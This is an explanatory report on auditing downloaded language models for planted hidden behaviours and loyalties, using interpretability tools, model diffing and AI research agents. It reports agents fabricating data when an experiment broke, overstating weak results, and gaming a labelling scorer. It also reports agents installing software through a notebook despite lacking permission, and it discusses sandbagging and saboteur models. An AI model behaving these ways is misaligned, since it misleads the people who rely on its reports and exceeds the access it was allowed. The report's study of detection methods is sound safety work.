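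Even when agents looked at the right evidence, they often failed to think of the right explanation, as with the programming features. Having the evidence in plain English didn't solve this. One model's replies became more and more excited as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for flattery, although Petri's summaries described it directly. The AI judge had an easier job, because checking whether evidence fits a known answer takes much less insight than thinking of the answer.

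These findings are about a small AI model, so the percentages don't carry over to people. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. But a newcomer to Neuronpedia also has a long list of features and no answer to check them against. How a tool presents its results could make a big difference, since the SAE features and oracle answers were too long and noisy for the agent until Sheshadri and colleagues applied several filters.

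### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle spares the auditor from reading lists of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer plain-language questions about the original's activations. An auditor uses one as follows:

1. Run the suspect model on a prompt and save its residual vectors, usually from a middle layer.
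2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "Does the assistant have a hidden goal?", with a placeholder for each saved vector.
3. Add each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at its placeholder, in an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula stretches or shrinks v to the length of h, so only the direction of v matters. In the four-number example, the saved vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) would have the same effect on the oracle, although the second contains ten times as much "praise".

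An oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions it can't see, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations. Training took 10 hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Beginners can skip this training for the models that Karvonen and colleagues covered, because the team published trained oracles, code and a demo.

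The oracles' training included no activations from fine-tuned models, but they worked on several such models. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. Oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. The team wrote two questions for each of the secret-keeping tasks and kept the one that did better on separate test prompts, so the wording evidently matters.

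At a rate of 21%, the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and its answers don't show which ones are guesses. If an auditor asks which company the assistant favours, the oracle may well name one even if the assistant favours none. The auditor should therefore ask the oracle the same question about a model that nobody suspects.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If the prompt was about company A, the oracle could name company A without detecting any favouritism. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. For the open models, the oracles stated the right fact, such as the person's favourite food, about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before oracle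 training. The oracles were therefore getting some information from the activations that wasn't in the text, but not reliably. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an auditor who gets a "no" can't easily tell whether the oracle has a blind spot or the model lacks the behaviour.

### Comparing the model with its earlier self

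Many downloaded assistants are modified versions of a model that is also public. None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups made use of this, but it may be the easiest way to find some hidden behaviours. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

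δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Suppose the four-number model has an average vector of (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) before fine-tuning and (0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) afterwards. The difference is (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0), which is half a unit of "praise of this company", even though the texts were unrelated to the company. The logit lens would score this difference 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No".

In a real model trained to give risky financial advice, the words that best matched the difference included "stocks" and "investments". When the team steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply included references to high-growth stocks and tripling the risk.

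Minder and colleagues tested whether this helps an investigator by giving the results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what 33 models had learned. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant the answer had roughly the right subject.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
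| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Chat alone | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 in the same role. The differences helped a weaker model even more, which suggests that a good tool can partly make up for an investigator's lack of skill.

The calculation is easy because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The auditor can therefore run the two models one after the other and keep only five average vectors from each. Reading the result takes more care, because the auditor must adjust the steering strength until the output is distorted but still coherent. Karvonen and colleagues got equally good results without that adjustment by giving the same kind of difference to an oracle.

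These successes probably depend on how narrow the training was. If every example is about risky investments, a model can reduce its training error by representing that theme everywhere, even in unrelated text. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of ordinary and training text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace.

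Minder and colleagues warn against treating models with planted behaviours as realistic stand-ins for ordinary assistants. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this lack of realism may make AuditBench too easy. Planted behaviours could also make a test too hard. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to deceive investigators may be harder to catch than models that developed a bad behaviour by accident.

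How to check a downloaded assistant depends on who might have tampered with it. If somebody used a small set of examples to train a loyalty into a popular model, comparing the download with the official release is probably the best first test. But the comparison won't reveal a loyalty that the maker built into the main training, because the official release has it too.

### What finding nothing shows

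Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant secretly serves a company. The user audits it by a method that works as often as AuditBench's agent did with chat alone, and finds nothing. If such an audit never accuses an innocent model, the remaining suspicion is

(0.10 × 0.645) / (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) = 0.0645 / 0.9645 ≈ 6.7%

Out of 1,000 such assistants, about 100 would serve a company. The audit would wrongly pass 64 or 65 of them, along with the 900 that don't. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

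| Success rate | Where the rate comes from | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | AuditBench's hardest models, average over all set-ups | 8.0% |
| 35.5% | AuditBench, chat alone | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | AuditBench, best tool | 4.5% |
| 91% | Activation differences, narrow fine-tuning | 1.0% |

Trying a different method is a better use of time than repeating the audit, because the same behaviours tend to escape each time. If five runs were independent and each had a 35.5% chance of finding the behaviour, five failures would reduce the suspicion to 1.2%. The runs are not independent, so the real reduction is smaller. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but the bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 on the model described above. If an assistant's loyalty is as hard to find as that bias, a fifth conversation will probably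 miss it too.

The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms, which can't be confirmed from AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues report no runs on a model without a hidden behaviour, and they told the agent that one existed. The scoring was also lenient, because one correct guess in ten was enough. If every chat-only run had submitted ten different guesses, only about one guess in 28 would have been right. A user who doesn't know the answer would have ten guesses to check.

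False alarm rates vary widely across the studies that measured them. The sandbagging investigators wrongly suspected all three harmless models at first, and still suspected two at the end. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. When Lamerton and Roger told an auditing agent whom a model might serve and in what circumstances, the agent also drew loyal-looking answers from unmodified models, in one case in 70% of conversations.

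False alarms barely change what a clean result means, but they make an accusation much weaker evidence. The next table uses the same 10% starting suspicion and 35.5% success rate.

| False-alarm rate | Suspicion after finding nothing | Suspicion after a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 44% |
| 30% | 9.3% | 12% |

Even if the audit wrongly flags only one innocent assistant in twenty, a positive result is more likely to be false than true. Before publicising one, the user could run the same audit on several comparable assistants and see how many of them also appear to serve a company. Ideally, someone else would hide which assistant is which.

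## What do newcomers manage, and what do they learn only by practice?

Researchers and AI agents carried out nearly all of these audits, so the results don't show how a newcomer would do. Some of the earliest evidence about newcomers comes from Neuronpedia, which began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how members of the public explained these neurons by playing a role-playing game. Players read short texts on which a neuron was active and described what the texts had in common, and a language model scored each description. Players needed no technical knowledge, and they submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

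GPT-4 was one of the best models at the time, so untrained people could clearly do this task. But the figure counts explanations rather than players, so a few devoted players may have written most of the good ones. The scoring also often ignored the surrounding words. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "black cat", the label "the word 'cat'" could score higher than the more accurate "'cat' after a colour".

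Labelling is one of the eight steps of an audit. In the game, the software chose the neuron, supplied the texts and marked the answer. Players didn't have to decide whether the neuron mattered, test whether it affected what the model wrote, or reach a verdict. Lin closed the game in early 2024 and refocused the site on researchers, because the game served only one part of one research question.

### What people find with a ready-made display

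*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) describes a panel placed beside a chat with Llama 2 Chat 13B. The panel showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which probes read from its activations and updated during the chat. Users could also hold an estimate at a value they chose, and the software then shifted the activations to match and produced a new answer.

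Nineteen people used a plain chat, the panel, and the panel with controls to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Nearly half found biased answers. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set the socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. Three got more detailed answers after setting the gender to male.

These users formed a suspicion and tested it by intervention without writing any code. But specialists had already chosen the four attributes, trained the probes, and set the ten layers and the strength of the changes. The participants weren't typical newcomers either, since nine had doctorates and 16 were students or researchers. A single new answer can also differ by chance, and nobody knew how many biases there were to find.

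The panel also took some thought to read. It showed one man as female, and the model was suggesting dresses to him. The panel correctly showed that the model was treating him as a woman, but a newcomer could easily mistake this for a fault in the display.

In October 2026 Neuronpedia presented the Drift Calibrator, an interface developed with the MIT Media Lab. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) seems to describe the experiment behind it. The 246 participants, recruited online in the United States, each had two ten-minute chats with Llama 3.1 8B. After each chat they rated the model on six traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Nobody saw a chart during the first chat. During the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart computed from the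 chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message and showed the history of each trait.

The study compared these ratings with scores computed from the model's activations:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the activation at the last token of the user's message, and v is the trait's direction. If a is the four-number model's final vector, (0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.0), and v is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), the score is 2.24 / 4 = 0.56.

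People who saw either chart predicted the scores more accurately than those who saw none, by 0.36 standard deviations. This means a random person with a chart would be more accurate than a random person without one about 60% of the time. People who saw the changing chart did better than those who saw the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model, but no more accurate.

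These results show that laypeople can read such a display, but not that they understood the model better, because the study graded their answers against the scores the changing chart displayed. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine readings from a whole conversation and couldn't just copy one. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chart's empathy score was negative on every turn, so the study counted this as a large error. The team had validated the scores using a set of chatbot instructions, and three readers, one of them an author of the study, had checked a sample of those instructions. They had not checked these conversations, so the score itself may have been wrong.

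In simulated chats with the ordinary assistant, messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Sycophancy is probably the trait most like the biases an auditor would look for.

*Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier MIT experiment, found less benefit. In it, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support, and about half saw a similar chart. Those who saw it rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and trusted their chatbot slightly more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13). But they didn't revise their instructions more often, end up with different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. The chart's reading for making things up was also only weakly related to the level the instructions asked for.

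### Data scientists who trusted the chart

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent this. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two public tools that explain predictions from tables of data. The team had planted six kinds of problem. For example, it changed the age of a tenth of the high earners in the data to 38, which produced a sharp spike in the chart. Only four people questioned the spike. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

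The team then surveyed 197 people and gave about half of them altered charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. Those people had less confidence in the model but were just as willing to deploy it. At most 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the score on a chart's axis.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But one person with two months' experience was worried by the spike, while another with four years' saw nothing worrying in a scrambled chart. The tool's design also mattered, since people read one tool's charts more accurately and with less effort than the other's.

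Open-source libraries for sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs make it easy to repeat one of the mistakes seen in Kaur and colleagues' study of other interpretability tools. A participant who didn't fully understand a tool reasoned that, since it was publicly available, it "must be doing something right". Kaur et al. (2024) cite several later studies in which practitioners and lay users also misused and over-trusted such tools.

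### How long does it take to learn?

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, and his co-author Smith write in a guide to the prerequisites for interpretability that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". Their own list begins with linear algebra. Most published learning times come from Nanda and from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research that puts its exercises online for free.

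In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics. By then, a learner should have coded a small transformer and be able to use activation patching, probes, pre-trained SAEs and the examples that most activate a feature on a model such as GPT-2 small. The learner can get help from a language model, as long as they can explain each technique correctly. They then practise on small, disposable projects of one to five days each.

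ARENA takes learners deeper into the code. In Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, an engineer counts 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter. *New ARENA material* describes one in which learners write their own attribution-graph program, including the hooks, arrow weights and pruning, before they use circuit-tracer. Circuit-tracer does all this in a few lines of code, so the course designers evidently think people should know how a graph is made before they rely on one.

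The table also draws on the *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report*; *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, which describes an ARENA-based course in Sydney and Melbourne; and *ARENA learning experience*, a learner's log.

| Route | Stated time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's first stage | At most a month, or about 200 hours | Core techniques and tools |
| Nanda's second stage | Two to four weeks | Small practice projects |
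| ARENA, taught in person | Four weeks | The whole course, including topics other than interpretability |
| ARENA, alone | 9.3 weeks, as participants estimated | The same |
| Australian course | 14 full Saturdays, plus study during the week | ARENA material, with mentoring |
| One self-taught learner | 42.7 hours | Parts of ARENA, with some exercises skipped |

Nanda's first two stages take six to eight weeks of full-time work, after which a learner is ready to attempt longer projects. Far more people could do that than a doctorate, but few would do it just to check one downloaded assistant. The Australian course suits people with jobs better, and 19 of its 21 participants finished.

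ARENA asks participants to rate their own skill out of ten before and after the course. The ratings below cover three cohorts and come from the 5.0 report, the *ARENA 6.0 Impact Report* and the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*.

| Cohort | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Testing language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
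| 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Interpretability had the smallest gain in every cohort, and testing models had the largest. Confidence in narrower skills rose more. In the 8.0 cohort, confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. A task with a known end product seems easier to master than a field where learners must decide what to build, although confidence isn't the same as skill. In the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, about equal numbers of participants thought, looking back, that they had overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged their starting level. Participants had also won their places through competitive selection, so ordinary users would probably learn more slowly.

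### What mentors and failed projects teach

Some of the knowledge that researchers once picked up from each other is now in writing. Nanda warns learners to leave out a prompt's first token when they average activations, because its values are often abnormally large. If the first of ten tokens has a value of 50 for "praise" and the other nine have a value of 1, the average is 5.9, and 5 of that comes from the first token, whose value has nothing to do with praise. *Neural Transparency* reports that shorter instructions gave stronger readings than longer ones with the same meaning, and that readings were unstable unless the sentences were complete and properly punctuated.

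Other advice works only partly as a written rule. The table sorts Nanda's.

| Task | The rule | What the rule leaves to practice or a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Extend a published paper a little, or ask a mentor for a question | Sensing which questions are worth asking and can be answered |
| Exploring | Change approach after two hours without learning anything | Noticing that the last two hours taught nothing |
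| Doubting a neat result | List the possible flaws and rival explanations, then test them | Designing an experiment that separates them |
| Stopping | Review every one or two weeks, and move on unless the project looks truly promising | Giving up an idea one has grown attached to |

On designing experiments, Nanda is "not sure how to teach it other than through experience", and suggests studying the experiments in papers one admires. Nanda also warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one, and recommends making this mistake once or twice. In a practice project, it wastes a few days, but an auditor who makes it may wrongly accuse a company in public. Experienced researchers make such mistakes too, and Nanda is sure that at least one paper from the previous year or two that lists Nanda as an author is substantially false.

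A mentor can shorten the process. When Nanda began supervising, the effect of a weekly conversation was surprising, and Nanda now considers pressing people to abandon a failing direction one of the most valuable parts of the job. The newcomers Nanda mentors in MATS, a programme lasting several months, often publish a paper at a leading conference. They were also selected for the programme, so mentoring doesn't explain all of their speed.

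Nanda's rules for when to stop suit a researcher who can choose among many projects. An auditor must judge a particular model, and can change methods but not the question. The rules don't cover how many methods must fail before the auditor can justifiably report that nothing was found.

Repeating a published experiment lets a learner practise on a question somebody else has chosen. *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt to reproduce Anthropic's Jacobian lens on GPT-2. The official code wouldn't run on the author's older Mac, so the author rewrote it and checked the new version in two ways. With J set to the identity matrix, the output matched the logit lens exactly, as it should. The calculated effects of small changes also matched the measured effects to within about one part in a million.

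Anyone could run those two checks from a list, and they make a programming error a much less likely cause of the failure, but they don't identify the actual cause. GPT-2 may be too small to have the structure that the lens detects, or the prompts may have been unsuitable. Choosing between these explanations takes the kind of experiment design that Nanda can't reduce to instructions.

### "For absolutely everyone, for free"

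Lin announced the open-source version of Neuronpedia with the promise of "Interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free". This is accurate about price and permission, since anybody can browse the site, copy its code and run a private version. But in the same post Lin says the site's purpose is to accelerate research, and Karny and colleagues describe it as a platform for researchers and others with a technical background.

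In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that starting on interpretability research often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", and they had good examples. Zach Goldfine, who was still working through the ARENA exercises, built a program that lets a coding agent replicate papers. He used it to produce a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs, which suggests that newcomers from other fields can contribute ideas as well as labour.

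But both already had technical skills, and producing an experiment is easier than knowing whether to trust its result. Lin and colleagues hoped to see Goldfine's program compared with replications done by hand. They also showed a one-line InterpKit command that steers GPT-2 towards "aquatic" and away from "earth". The user has to choose the layer (8 in this command) and the strength (2). Nanda calls the strength crucial because a steered model's behaviour varies so much with it.

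### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have given these libraries to some novices but not others and compared their audits. Karny and colleagues came closest, but their participants used a finished display and had no hidden behaviour to find.

A direct test would randomly assign people who can follow a Python tutorial to three groups. Each person would have a day to judge one model, which would either have a planted loyalty or be harmless but odd. The first group could chat with the model and have it continue raw text. The second could also use SAELens, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer, and the third would have these tools and an hour with a mentor. Interpretability researchers would do the same task with and without the tools.

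The main results would be how often each group identified the loyalty and how often it accused a harmless model. The organisers should also record how confident people were, and which controls they ran before reaching a verdict. Suppose these were the success rates on the loyal models:

| | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 30% | 45% |
| Researchers | 45% | 75% |

In this invented case, the tools bring newcomers up to the level of researchers who don't have them, but when both groups use the tools, the gap between them widens from 15 points to 30. An owner worried about their assistant would care most about the 45%, while a newspaper deciding whether to print an amateur's accusation would care more about how often newcomers accuse a harmless model.

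To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 30% and 45% this gives 160 people per group, or 320 for the two groups of newcomers, not counting anyone who audits the harmless models. Karny and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and at that rate 320 eight-hour audits would cost about $31,000. People who can program would expect more, and finding several hundred of them who have never tried interpretability may be harder than paying them.

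## Can AI agents do the expert's part?

A user can give interpretability work to a coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, instead of spending weeks learning to do it. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs, then uses the output to choose its next step. The user might write, "Find out whether this model favors company A over its competitors, and which features are responsible." The agent then chooses a library, loads the model, writes the prompts, runs the interventions and reports the results.

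*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks the system, "Why do you think that?" One approach in the agenda would let people like this doctor query and edit models in ordinary language.

Library developers already expect agents to use their libraries. Lin suggests adding "use the interp-engine.org library" to a prompt and leaving the rest to the agent. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes a smaller library with ready-made workflows that an agent can run alone, including one that looks for the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. Larson's planned tool for TransformerLens would have Claude draft adapters, which the library's test suite can check against the Hugging Face originals. An explanation of a model has no original to compare it with, so researchers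 test agents on problems that humans have already solved.

### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests ten agents on a problem that anyone with a ready-made SAE has to solve. The agent receives a concept, such as cats, tax filing or the Portuguese language, and must find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It writes short texts and sees which features activate, with no limit on the number of rounds, then submits one feature. Each agent did all 20 tasks three times, without internet access.

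For every task, Tan and colleagues had a reference feature, taken from Neuronpedia's presets or chosen by a standard selection procedure. They scored the agents' features on texts that the agents never saw, using three measures:

rank = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

selectivity = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

steering = 100 × (T_feature − T_control) / 4

r is a feature's average position when all the features are sorted by strength on texts about the concept. One agent's Portuguese feature ranked about 643rd and the reference feature 13th, which gives a rank score of 4. AUROC is the chance that the feature is stronger on a text about the concept than on an unrelated or confusable one. An AUROC of 95% gives a selectivity of 90. For steering, the feature's direction is added to the model, and an AI judge rates from 0 to 4 how much the concept appears in the model's answers. The control is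 no steering or steering in a random direction, whichever scores higher.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |

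The agents were nearly as good as the reference at finding features that distinguish between texts. But the reference features raised the judge's rating by 2.3 points on average, while the best agent's raised it by only 1.3. An auditor has more need of features that affect the model's output, because a feature that detects praise of a company may play no part in producing it.

While searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with a reading of 32.9 on a sentence about a cat. It then tried the phrases "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave readings of 44.0 and 24.5. The candidate was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it and submitted the reference feature, which gave 1.3 and 0 on the same phrases. Anyone auditing a model for loyalty to a company called Apple or Shell would need the same test.

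The same model did much worse with Portuguese. It sensibly compared a sentence about going to the bakery in three languages, but then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81) or the Spanish (1.19). Steering with this feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for patients' symptoms. Its feature activated at 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and it dismissed this as negligible in its report. Other failures came from not testing at all. In 21 of its 60 searches, Claude Sonnet 5 had the reference feature on its list of candidates but never tried it directly.

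The gap between the agents and a human expert is less certain than the table suggests. Tan and colleagues used the scoring texts to select most of the reference features, which gave the reference an advantage. The Portuguese reference feature looks less impressive on texts that the agents wrote, where it gave higher readings for an English passage about the Portuguese language (33.7) and a French passage about Brazil (45.6) than for the Portuguese sentences in the same tests. On the real-estate task, the agents' features steered far more strongly than the reference (90 or more, against 39), although a third to a half of the resulting answers were broken text.

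### Explaining what a part of the model does

Working out what an unfamiliar component does is a broader and harder job than finding a feature for a named concept. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this job with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformers with 163 components to explain. The answers are known because other researchers had made each transformer from a short computer program. They then retrained it to look more like an ordinary model.

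One of these transformers reads a list of letters and, after each letter, outputs the fraction so far that are "x", so c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. The agent receives five input-output examples and a list of the components that matter. It has to describe each component and say what the whole model computes.

Khan and colleagues built HyVE, an agent that follows a fixed order. It observes a component's activations, proposes what the component does, designs an intervention such as activation patching, and runs it. If the result contradicts the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. They ran it with four language models.

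| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Quality of test plans, out of 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The task in the first row is easier than it looks, because there were only five types of role and 72 of the 163 components had the same one. An agent that always gave that answer would have scored 44%.

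The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, though almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often missed part of the hypothesis. In one case from the study, an agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier words. It then planned to switch off a neuron and see whether performance dropped, which could show that the neuron mattered but not that it combined anything.

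An untested explanation can be as correct as a tested one, which makes the problem hard to see. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from HyVE, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 75% to 65% for Claude and only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, using the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed steps. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did, but ran a causal test on only 15. On 12 it only observed the model it was studying, and on the other four it never loaded that model and inferred the task from the examples.

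Guessing from examples works well when the task is to count letters, but it would work badly for an assistant with a hidden loyalty, because its ordinary answers show no sign of that loyalty.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had described the most tasks correctly in the small transformers, but it got seven of these ten components wrong, often because it treated a signal in the logit lens as proof that a component caused the answer. Someone who chose an agent by its benchmark score could therefore have chosen the worst one for a real model.

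### Did the agent work it out or remember it?

Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John sentence, which Makelov and colleagues used to test patching, out of their benchmark. Researchers have spent years studying how GPT-2 completes it, so including it would have been a mistake, because an agent could describe the circuit GPT-2 uses from memory instead of finding it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about this circuit, without letting it run anything, and it listed attention heads by number and described their roles.

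Their research agent had used the same model, and it seemed to compete well with human experts on six published analyses. The agent never mentioned recognising the Mary and John problem while working on it, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. Its answers weren't perfect either, so nothing in the reports revealed the memorisation.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled numbers into the results:

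result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy barely changed until α exceeded 0.7, then dropped sharply, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. At lower noise levels, it may have recognised the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

The agent made about 14 tool calls for each component but did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single prompt. The published answers used for marking were also less reliable than they should have been. One paper had described an attention head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that word only 42% of the time.

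In an audit, an agent may repeat what it has read in the news, just as it may repeat a memorised paper. An agent inspecting a DeepSeek model, for example, has probably read that DeepSeek's models censor certain topics, and could write a convincing report about censorship whatever the activations show. A user can adapt the scrambling test to check for this by having one agent run the experiments and a second interpret the real and shuffled results separately. If the second agent reaches the same verdict from both, it didn't base that verdict on the results.

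### Agents that want good news

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025) draws on several months of using agents for research at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. It describes an agent that was asked to find interesting features in a model trained on DNA and rediscovered one that Goodfire's researchers had reported in a paper. Agents also have some knowledge of almost every field. A machine-learning specialist might not recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the letter groups that end a gene's protein-coding instructions, but an agent would. An agent auditing a downloaded assistant would likewise have some knowledge of company A's industry and its past scandals, which helps in choosing a fair competitor.

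Most of the agents' failures were overly optimistic. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data and plot the trend it expected to find. Agents presented an F1 score of 0.5 as a "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that resulted from an error. Goodfire attributes this to a lack of tacit expertise, because there is no general rule for when to accept a negative result or when a result is too good to be true. It expected many of these behaviours to fade as models improved. In the meantime, it had a second agent criticise the first one's work, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in code by Claude Sonnet 4.

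Goodfire also recommends letting agents work in a notebook, a document that keeps code, results and comments together, and released a free tool for this. Notebooks make an agent's work easier to review, but the tool needs its own security because some agents that weren't allowed to install software the normal way found they could do it through the notebook.

An agent with a score to aim for can also go wrong by chasing the score. In autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tools much like Neuronpedia's and asked it to label SAE features. On 27 features, its labels scored 81.6%, just below the 83.8% of an ordinary automatic method that does no experiments. In one run, the agent tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times, trying to gain another two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because what it learned that way didn't raise the score.

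Interpretability experts who labelled the same features scored only 67.6%. Their labels covered exceptions and weaker activations, and the AI scorer applied such labels less accurately. For one feature, "The phrase 'so far'" got 97.5% on one of the tests, while an expert's fuller description, which included "thus far" and "to date", got 59%. So the agent had learned to write labels that suited the scorer, and a user who judged labels by their scores would have preferred the less accurate ones.

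The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Labelling all 16,384 features in the dictionary would therefore cost about $6,400 to $28,000, so a private user would have to choose a few features first. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents also choose the features, by writing sets of prompts and searching for features that distinguish one set from another.

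### Stronger models and stricter procedures

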